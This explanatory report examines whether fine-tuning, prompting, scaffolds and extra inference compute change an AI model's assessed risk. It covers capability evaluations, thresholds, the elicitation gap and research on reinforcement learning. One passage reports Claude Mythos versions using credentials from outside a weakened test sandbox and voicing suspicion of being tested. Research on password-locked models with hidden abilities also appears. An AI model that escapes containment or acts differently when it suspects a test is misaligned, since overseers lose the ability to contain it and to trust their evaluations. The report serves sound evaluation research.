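# Whether improving an AI model by fine-tuning, prompting or better tools changes its assessed risk

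## How a model's risk is assessed, and how a model improves after its main training

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on a very large body of data to do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code or answering questions about chemistry. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Before releasing a leading model, a developer usually tests whether it could seriously help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and the results influence how strictly the developer safeguards it. The model can still improve after those tests if the developer trains it further, or if users find better instructions for it or connect it to better tools. People disagree about whether such an improvement adds a new risk or only reveals one that the tests missed, and the answer affects when a model needs testing again.

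### How a model is built and improved

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, says that developers build a model in stages, of which the main and usually most expensive is pre-training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths, called weights or parameters, store what the model has learned. A model that has processed enough English Romantic poetry, for example, can recognise an unfamiliar poem in the same style and write another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

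Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It changes the same weights, usually with much less data and computation than the main training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the desired material or answers. A general model might train on a large collection of radiological images to handle new scans better. Reinforcement learning uses rewards. For example, the model attempts a maths problem many times, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of working that led to right answers more likely. Where no checker exists, human ratings can supply the reward. Fine-tuning can require very little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model.

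Other methods don't change the model's weights. Prompting means choosing the instructions and context given with a request. Someone who wants a letter translated may get a better result by stating who will read it and including two earlier translations to imitate. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. Without one, a model asked for a program writes it in a single pass, and any mistakes remain. A scaffold can run the program, return the error message and let the model try again until the program works.

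The last method is to spend more computation on each answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until it meets a grinder and stays dry until it drowns. A system that answered straight away produced "sugar cube", with a line-by-line justification. A reasoning system, which generates intermediate steps before its final answer, went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle and settled on the coffee bean. (The line between this and fine-tuning is blurred, since developers also train reasoning systems to make good use of the extra steps.)

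A post-training enhancement is any technique that raises a model's performance after pre-training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Elicitation is any effort to get the best performance out of a model, by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. The two terms cover much the same techniques, but testers use "elicitation" for the effort to find out what a model can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements in AI since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

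### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a threat, which specifies who might do what harm and which part of it the model would make easier. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of safety commitments that Claude's developer, Anthropic, has since replaced, describes a typical threat. In it, a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, gets significant help from a model in obtaining and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

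Nobody can run that as an experiment, so testers use substitute tasks. In biology, the task may be planning research on a less dangerous subject. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from one such exercise, in which some expert teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, which leaves the results open to interpretation.

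Cybersecurity tests can imitate real conditions more closely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network, without planting a route through it for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI tested the models without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure ability. It also warned that the results show only the models' minimum capabilities. Stronger elicitation might have revealed more capability, and this shortfall is called the elicitation gap.

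The tester then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic defined its thresholds as levels, fixed in advance, that signalled a meaningful increase in risk under the existing safeguards if a model reached them. It promised to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless comprehensive testing showed that the model was sufficiently below it. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the model has reached Critical in cybersecurity, which means that "with the right tools and access" it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

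Thresholds of this sort are described in words, so someone has to judge whether numerical test results meet them. thezvi complains that Anthropic's verdicts are ultimately "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number in the biology tests would have triggered the next threshold, though he agrees with the company that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. The complaint is partly fair, but a fixed pass mark would be only as good as the tasks used to set it.

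The results go into a system card, a document that the developer publishes about a model and its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows the approach just described. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, lists the evaluations used for particular thresholds, and has sections on threat modelling and safeguards. According to the card's verdicts, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, while only Astra reaches High for self-improvement.

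### The four parts of a risk profile

A model's risk profile is an assessor's overall judgement of its risk. It covers the model's capability score, what the model tends to do, what safeguards it has, and who can use it. Anthropic's releases separate these parts unusually clearly because the company sells one model in two forms. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model, and the company kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November.

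The evaluations above measure what the model can do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures.

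How a model tends to behave is separate from what it can do, since a more able model may misbehave less often than a weaker one. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But both versions of Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic concedes makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

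Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards. Fable has classifiers, programs that screen requests and block those for high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the screening has become more precise, but the drop in blocks alone doesn't show this, because looser screening would also reduce them.

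The last part is who has access to the model. Anyone can use Fable. Organisations must apply to a verification programme for direct access to Mythos, but Claude Enterprise customers can also use it through a security product that scans their code. Other developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, after which they can no longer control its safeguards or who uses it.

The same weights can have two risk profiles. An upgrade can also raise one part of a profile while lowering another. In version 5.2, for example, skill went up and sandbox escapes went down.

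### A score of 40, then a score of 65

In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks, having decided beforehand to require stronger safeguards if it scores 60 or more. The model scores 40, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. Over the next month, someone fine-tunes the model on a few thousand worked examples, without repeating the pre-training, and it now scores 65 on the same tasks. Real cases are less tidy, but using a single number as the threshold and a test with no noise isolates the disagreement about the gain.

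One view is that the first assessment was wrong. If a month of modest work was enough to reach 65, then 65 was within reach on the day of release, and the 40 reflected how hard the testers had tried. On this view, the danger was there from the start, and people learned about it during the month.

Someone else may conclude from the same figures that the risk is new. On this view, the released model could not do what the fine-tuned one does. The examples and further training added something new to the weights, so the assessment at release correctly described a different model. This conclusion is harder to defend if the gain came from a better scaffold, because the weights that score 65 are then identical to those that scored 40.

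A third answer is that risk depends not only on the scores but also on who did the fine-tuning and who has the result. Models with the same score of 65 can differ completely in their exposure to users. The developer may have fine-tuned the model in its own laboratory and kept it there, so that no outsider can use it. A customer may have fine-tuned it through a service that the developer monitors and can switch off. Or a stranger may have fine-tuned downloaded weights and posted the result online, in which case nobody can take it back.

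### The pace of upgrades in 2026

In 2026 developers upgrade existing models within weeks or months, so the question matters more than it would if they left each model unchanged for years. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Version 5.1 followed twelve weeks later, on 1 September, and version 5.2 ten weeks after that, on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses the word "upgraded" for the change.

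OpenAI has updated some of its models even faster. On 7 October it published a card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two existing models. Its list of such documents, *Deployment safety*, includes an addendum for a further Luna update dated 29 October, 22 days later. In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the Hindi daily Amar Ujala counted 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 for the year to that point. That count mixes upgrades with new models.

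It is hard to tell from outside whether a new version came from fine-tuning or a new pre-training run. The version number doesn't show which, and Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models. The type of document a developer publishes gives only a rough hint. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and three weeks later gave GPT-6.2 its own system card.

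## Base capability and elicited capability

A capability score reflects both the model and the effort someone put into getting it to perform well. In the hypothetical example of the 100 hacking tasks, the company's testers got a score of 40 from the model, and someone else got 65 after fine-tuning it for a month. People usually talk as if a model either has an ability or lacks it, which leaves out this effort. A definition that specifies the effort removes some of the confusion.

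### Capability at a stated budget

A model's elicited capability at budget b is its best score over all elicitation methods that cost at most b:

E(b) = the highest score(m) among all methods m with cost(m) ≤ b

The cost includes computation, data and skilled labour, all of which can be expressed in dollars for simplicity. E(b) never falls as the budget grows, because someone with more money can still use a cheaper method.

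Suppose a model scores 40 on the hacking tasks with a plain prompt, which costs almost nothing. The best method for up to $1,000 is a scaffold, which raises the score to 52, and the best for up to $20,000 is fine-tuning, which raises it to 65. Plotted against the budget, these scores form a rising curve. The low-budget end of that curve is base capability, meaning what the model does with a plain prompt and no added tools or training.

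The elicitation gap is the vertical distance E(B) − s on the same graph, where s is the score from an evaluation and B is a larger budget than the evaluation used. If testers spend $1,000 well and score 52, the gap at $20,000 is 13 points. If they spend the same $1,000 on a badly written scaffold and score 45, the gap is 20 points. Better work for the same money would close 7 of those 20 points, and closing the other 13 would take a bigger budget.

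The gap has a definite size only for a stated budget B. With hundreds of millions of dollars, a person could train a different model from scratch, and the result would not be evidence about this one. A sensible choice for B is the amount that the people in the threat scenario could plausibly spend, which is far more for a government than for a graduate working alone.

Nobody can calculate E(b) exactly, because nobody can try every method. Any test gives a lower bound, as AISI warned about its own hacking results. The phrase "all methods" is ambiguous. If it includes methods that nobody has invented yet, the curve is fixed once the developer finishes training the model, and later discoveries only correct estimates of it. If it includes only known methods, the curve rises whenever someone publishes a better technique. People who disagree about whether a revealed ability counts as new risk may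 be using different definitions.

### Fine-tuning as a measuring tool

Prompting often fails to show everything a model can do, so testers also fine-tune. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested how well fine-tuning works on models with abilities that ordinary prompts didn't bring out. The researchers knew how capable each model was, so they could compare that with its score after fine-tuning.

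Good demonstrations usually recovered the ability. In tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. In one task, explaining the faults in a piece of code, the models stayed well below their known level even with good demonstrations.

Poor demonstrations recovered the models' ability less reliably. When the researchers fine-tuned models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the fine-tuned models outperformed it but often fell far short of their own known ability. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't fix this. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the ability if the researchers could recognise good answers and the initial demonstrations weren't too poor.

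These were small models by current standards, so the exact numbers of examples may not carry over. The dependence on good demonstrations should matter more now, because people can't always supply a demonstration as good as a leading model's best work. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists the lack of good enough demonstrations among several ordinary reasons why fine-tuning can fall short. Another is that a model's best strategy may be one no human would think to demonstrate. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, and an agent trained to imitate the humans could lose that advantage. Supervised fine-tuning may also need more examples than the testers have. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it fails if the graders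 can't tell a model's best work from its second best.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

The budget definition is based on the resources a method uses, so it doesn't separate methods that bring out an existing ability from methods that add a new one. Even a prompt can add an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of a model that has to translate French words. Asking it to imitate a professional translator is a fair test, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt supplies the ability being tested.

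With fine-tuning, it is harder to tell whether the model gained a new capability or already had it. Four criteria seem promising: how few examples are enough, how much training was needed, whether the gain carries over to tasks the model wasn't trained on, and whether the model could already succeed before fine-tuning if given many attempts.

The argument from few examples is that a handful of them can't contain much information. One worked program doesn't explain how to program, so a model that writes good code after seeing it must have had nearly all of the skill beforehand. This is persuasive for the single demonstrations above. But needing many examples doesn't show that an ability is new, since the multiple-choice ability was there from the start and took hundreds of examples to recover. A few examples can also teach something new. A student who knows algebra but has never seen anyone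 complete the square may need only one example to solve a whole class of equations. Something similar may have happened in an experiment described below, in which worked solutions to 20 hard problems per training round, followed by reinforcement learning, let a model solve many problems it previously couldn't.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one recognisable group of problems also restored performance on other groups. The demonstrations can't have supplied the answers to those other problems, which suggests that the ability was already there. But teachers also treat success on new problems as a sign that a pupil has learned something rather than memorised the problems from class. This kind of carry-over therefore doesn't show on its own whether the demonstrations revealed an ability or taught it.

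Researchers on reinforcement learning read carry-over in this second way. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% on these chains, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78% instead of 58%. The paper treats this as a sign of acquired skill. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The gains extended to games with more numbers and to forms of expression not seen in training.

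Other experiments found much less carry-over. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate maths skills after reinforcement learning, yet mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. On problems that called for a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

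What models were trained on before reinforcement learning may explain some of the disagreement. *Select and Improve* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five sub-problems. Models that had already seen two-part examples improved substantially, while models that knew the separate skills but had seen no combinations didn't improve. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. Carry-over therefore rules out plain memorisation, but it can't show whether a general skill was hidden or newly learned.

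The amount of training looks more objective, but it is an unreliable measure of whether fine-tuning built new capability, because the effect of training depends heavily on what the model trains on. Fine-tuning that uses a tiny fraction of the computation used in pre-training seems unlikely to have built much, yet in one experiment discussed below, 100 steps of reinforcement learning turned some apparently impossible problems into ones that the model usually solved. In another, 450 steps made a model much more accurate without widening the range of problems it could solve. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but a rule that treated only training longer than 200 steps as building new capability would have misclassified both cases. Researchers sometimes instead express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match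 it.

### Success over many attempts

The remaining criterion asks whether the model could already do the task occasionally. Suppose that it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

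If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. More attempts don't help if p = 0.

Testers can apply this to the hacking model by running the original model 100 times on each task that only the fine-tuned version solves. If the original occasionally succeeds, fine-tuning has made an existing ability more reliable, but if it never does, fine-tuning has more likely taught a new one.

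It is difficult to establish that a model never solves a problem, though. A common statistical rule puts the upper limit for p, the chance of success on each attempt, at about 3/k after k failures in a row, with 95% confidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, so 128 failures show only that p is probably below 2.3%. If p were 0.001, the model would fail all 128 attempts about 88% of the time, but with 1,024 attempts it would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

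The probability p is almost never zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that a model assigns some tiny probability to every possible text, including correct solutions, unless the settings cut off unlikely words. In practice, success depends on how many attempts someone can afford. Repeated sampling is therefore another method on the budget curve, and its cost grows with k.

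Lucky guesses can also make a model look more capable than it is, especially in maths, where it can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read their models' solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. One model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school-level word problems, and 24 of them had at least one properly reasoned solution. On competition problems the figure was 5 out of 6, excluding one unclear case. Guessing was therefore a minor problem at the values of k (the number of attempts per problem) they used.

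For risk, it matters more whether the user can tell which attempt is right. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, even if nobody could have picked it out. Someone trying to break into a computer quickly finds out which attempt worked, but a person with 100 different plans for a laboratory procedure may have no practical way to find the good one, in which case a high pass@100 is of little use to them.

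### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Most of the evidence from repeated attempts concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker grades the model's answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training can add ability or only makes existing ability reliable, an effect called sharpening.

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for sharpening. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used six maths benchmarks, along with tests of programming and reasoning about images, and the maximum number of attempts per problem (k) ranged from 128 to 1,024. The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter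 starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a longer training run. The table gives its results on 821 difficult maths problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

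After training, the model's first-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. On a 30-problem maths competition, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed, but failed four that the starting model had solved.

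An invented example shows how the two columns can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the starting model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one. Wang and colleagues explain the crossing curves the same way, saying that training brings the model close to always solving some problems and leaves it unable to solve others.

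Part of the reason lies in how the training works. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (spread of rewards in the group + a tiny constant)

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because every reward and their average are 0, which makes every advantage 0. On a very hard problem, where each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time. This kind of reinforcement learning mostly strengthens successes that already happen, so it's not surprising that it looks like sharpening.

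Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, has no such restriction. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model clearly beat its starting model at every value of k. Fine-tuning can therefore extend what a model can do, at least when the new material comes from outside the model.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues came from ProRL, a project by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, and periodically reset the reference copy of the model, which training uses to keep the new version from drifting too far.

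Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the ProRL paper, then tested the ProRL models with far more attempts per question, from 1,024 to 16,384 depending on the task. Of about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of the large gains were sharpening. On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

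This weakens ProRL's case without refuting it. On three tasks, including a different graph-colouring problem, an earlier ProRL version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried. Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses are surely luck, because a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts can count as solved or unsolved by chance. But luck alone is unlikely to produce more than three losses for every gain.

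Two reports from November 2026 support the sharpening view, but the evidence in both is weaker than their wording suggests. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, and none of the ten unsolved problems became solvable, so the team cancelled a longer training run. It concedes that 30 problems are few and that it didn't try ProRL's recipe. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of training on school-level word problems. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and accuracy within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They describe this as "proving the knowledge was already there". The 94.5% does show that the model could already solve most of the problems. But pure sharpening would have left that number about where it was,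 so the rise of 2.4 points is, if anything, slight evidence against their conclusion. A separate test supports their conclusion better, because signals inside the model that distinguish sound reasoning from mistakes became no clearer during training.

Cai and colleagues tried to get past the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. They took five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sorted training problems by how many attempts each one needed. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. The tests were two maths competitions and a larger benchmark. Plain reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed 256 times, 226 became solvable. (The totals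 imply that 38 others went the opposite way.)

The result shows that a little outside help can widen a model's range. It's less clear that reinforcement learning caused this, since the teacher supplied the missing methods. The averages also hide some results that are hard to explain on the sharpening view. Reinforcement learning without a teacher raised one model's pass@256 on a competition from 12.2% to 36.7%, while another model's fell from 53.3% to 36.7% on a different competition. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth over 3 points, but these changes amount to five to seven problems.

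There is also some evidence from agentic tasks with many steps. *KARL* (2026) measured the best score among k attempts and reports that training went beyond sharpening. Of the tasks that the starting model had failed entirely, 37.2% became partly solved, and a third of those it had partly solved became fully solved. Only 6.4% of the solved tasks went back to partly solved. The ratio of gains to losses is much better than in the maths experiments, though going from no solution to a partial one is a modest new ability.

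Agents may behave differently because their tasks have many steps. Wang and colleagues accept that training sharpens existing abilities but reject the conclusion people usually draw from this. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of the time. Training that raises each step to 70% raises the whole to 0.7^5, or about 17%. The model has only become more reliable at things it could already do, yet it now regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before.

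Experiments tested the idea on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using invented algebra systems that the models could not have memorised. One of these described moves along a line in a letter code. The models were trained for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested on problems with two to five operations. Among the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. This shows how reinforcement learning can get round the zero-advantage obstacle. The model earns rewards on easy steps and gets better at hard problems that never gave any reward. The Llama and Gemma models became noticeably worse at some single operations that they had mastered before.

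Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, but that depends on their choice of 128 attempts. In their five-step example, the starting model has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000. A user who can run 1,000 attempts and recognise the right answer could probably get it from the starting model, though the trained model needs only about six attempts on average.

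## How much fine-tuning, prompting and tools add

Better elicitation can raise a model's score by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points, depending on the model, the test and what the first attempt left out. These gains are hard to compare across tests, because ten points on a maths test may take far more progress than ten points on a hacking test. Some researchers therefore express every gain in one unit, training computation.

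### Training computation as a common unit

Models of the same family generally score higher when developers train them with more computation, and better training methods also help. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, which lets people compare models built in different ways. For example, if a new method produces an equally good model with half the computation, a model trained that way with 10^25 arithmetic operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25.

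Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the same idea to improvements made after pre-training. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

1. Train a model with computation C and measure its score, p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that would produce a model scoring p* without the enhancement.
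4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose scores in a family of models rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. One model scores 40, and a better scaffold raises its score to 47. To get those 7 points from training alone, the developer would need x times the computation, where 10 × log₁₀(x) = 7, so x is 10^0.7, or about 5. On this test, the scaffold improves the model's performance as much as increasing its effective compute about fivefold.

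An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on how much extra training compute raises scores. If scores rose by only 2 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a 7-point improvement from the enhancement would match the effect of using 10^3.5, or about 3,200, times as much compute. A very large compute-equivalent gain can mean that the enhancement is excellent, or that extra training does little for that test.

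Davidson and colleagues calculated one gain this way from an experiment with verifiers, models that rate proposed solutions to maths problems so a system can submit the best one. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by 8 points. A model pre-trained with about 200 times more computation scored 20 points higher, so the better verifier was equivalent to about 8 times more computation (200^(8/20)). More often, the published data gave only a lower bound. On school-level word problems, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier outscored a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model took about 26 times more computation to train, so the gain from the verifier was more than 26-fold.

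### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to five kinds of published enhancements: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of those they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The table lists a few.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost (share of original training) | Computation per answer |
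|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a verifier | over 26 on one maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on one programming test | none | about 80 times |

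Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training, and sometimes under 0.01%. The survey estimates that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. The estimates leave out labour, which can be the larger expense. People judged 800,000 steps for the better verifier, which would have taken over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

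Davidson and colleagues surveyed existing results rather than running experiments. They took their numbers from papers that introduced the enhancements, and people who invent a method tend to report the tests on which it does well. Two of their 13 estimates compared models from different families. For step-by-step prompting, the large comparison model had too little training for its size, which inflated the gain, and newer models gave much lower estimates. A formula like the one in the worked example produced a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of enhancements on a maths test. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these results look implausibly high and don't put much confidence in any single number. Their survey is better evidence that cheap enhancements can produce large gains than it is for the size of any particular gain.

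Eli and Joel's follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to predict later gains in the same unit, but they described the work as containing a lot of guesswork ahead of planned experiments. The newer measurements below use plain scores or the length of tasks instead. Compute-equivalent gains are hard to calculate for current systems because outsiders have to guess how much computation went into a commercial model. The ratio is also undefined for many agent tasks. A model without tools can't run a program however long its developer trains it, so no value of C′ exists.

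### One model, two harnesses

On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score reflects how many actions the player needs compared with people.

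The Standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the history grew long, it used compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
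| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points with both at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

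OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, explains why memory matters so much here. It examines the poor results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction in its own tests of Astra.

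Only part of Astra's improvement over Sol came from the harness. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. A different harness raised Astra's score by another 37 points, to 99.9%. News reports compared that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW, which had made the same comparison, notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

ARC Prize considers both scores valid because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The adapter score is usually more relevant to a risk assessment. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use both settings, so ordinary users already have them. An assessor who tested hacking ability with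 a harness that discarded earlier reasoning could badly underestimate what those users would get.

### More computation for each task

A more general way to raise scores is to let an agent work for longer, which AISI measures in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task. The security company Irregular ran similar tests. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

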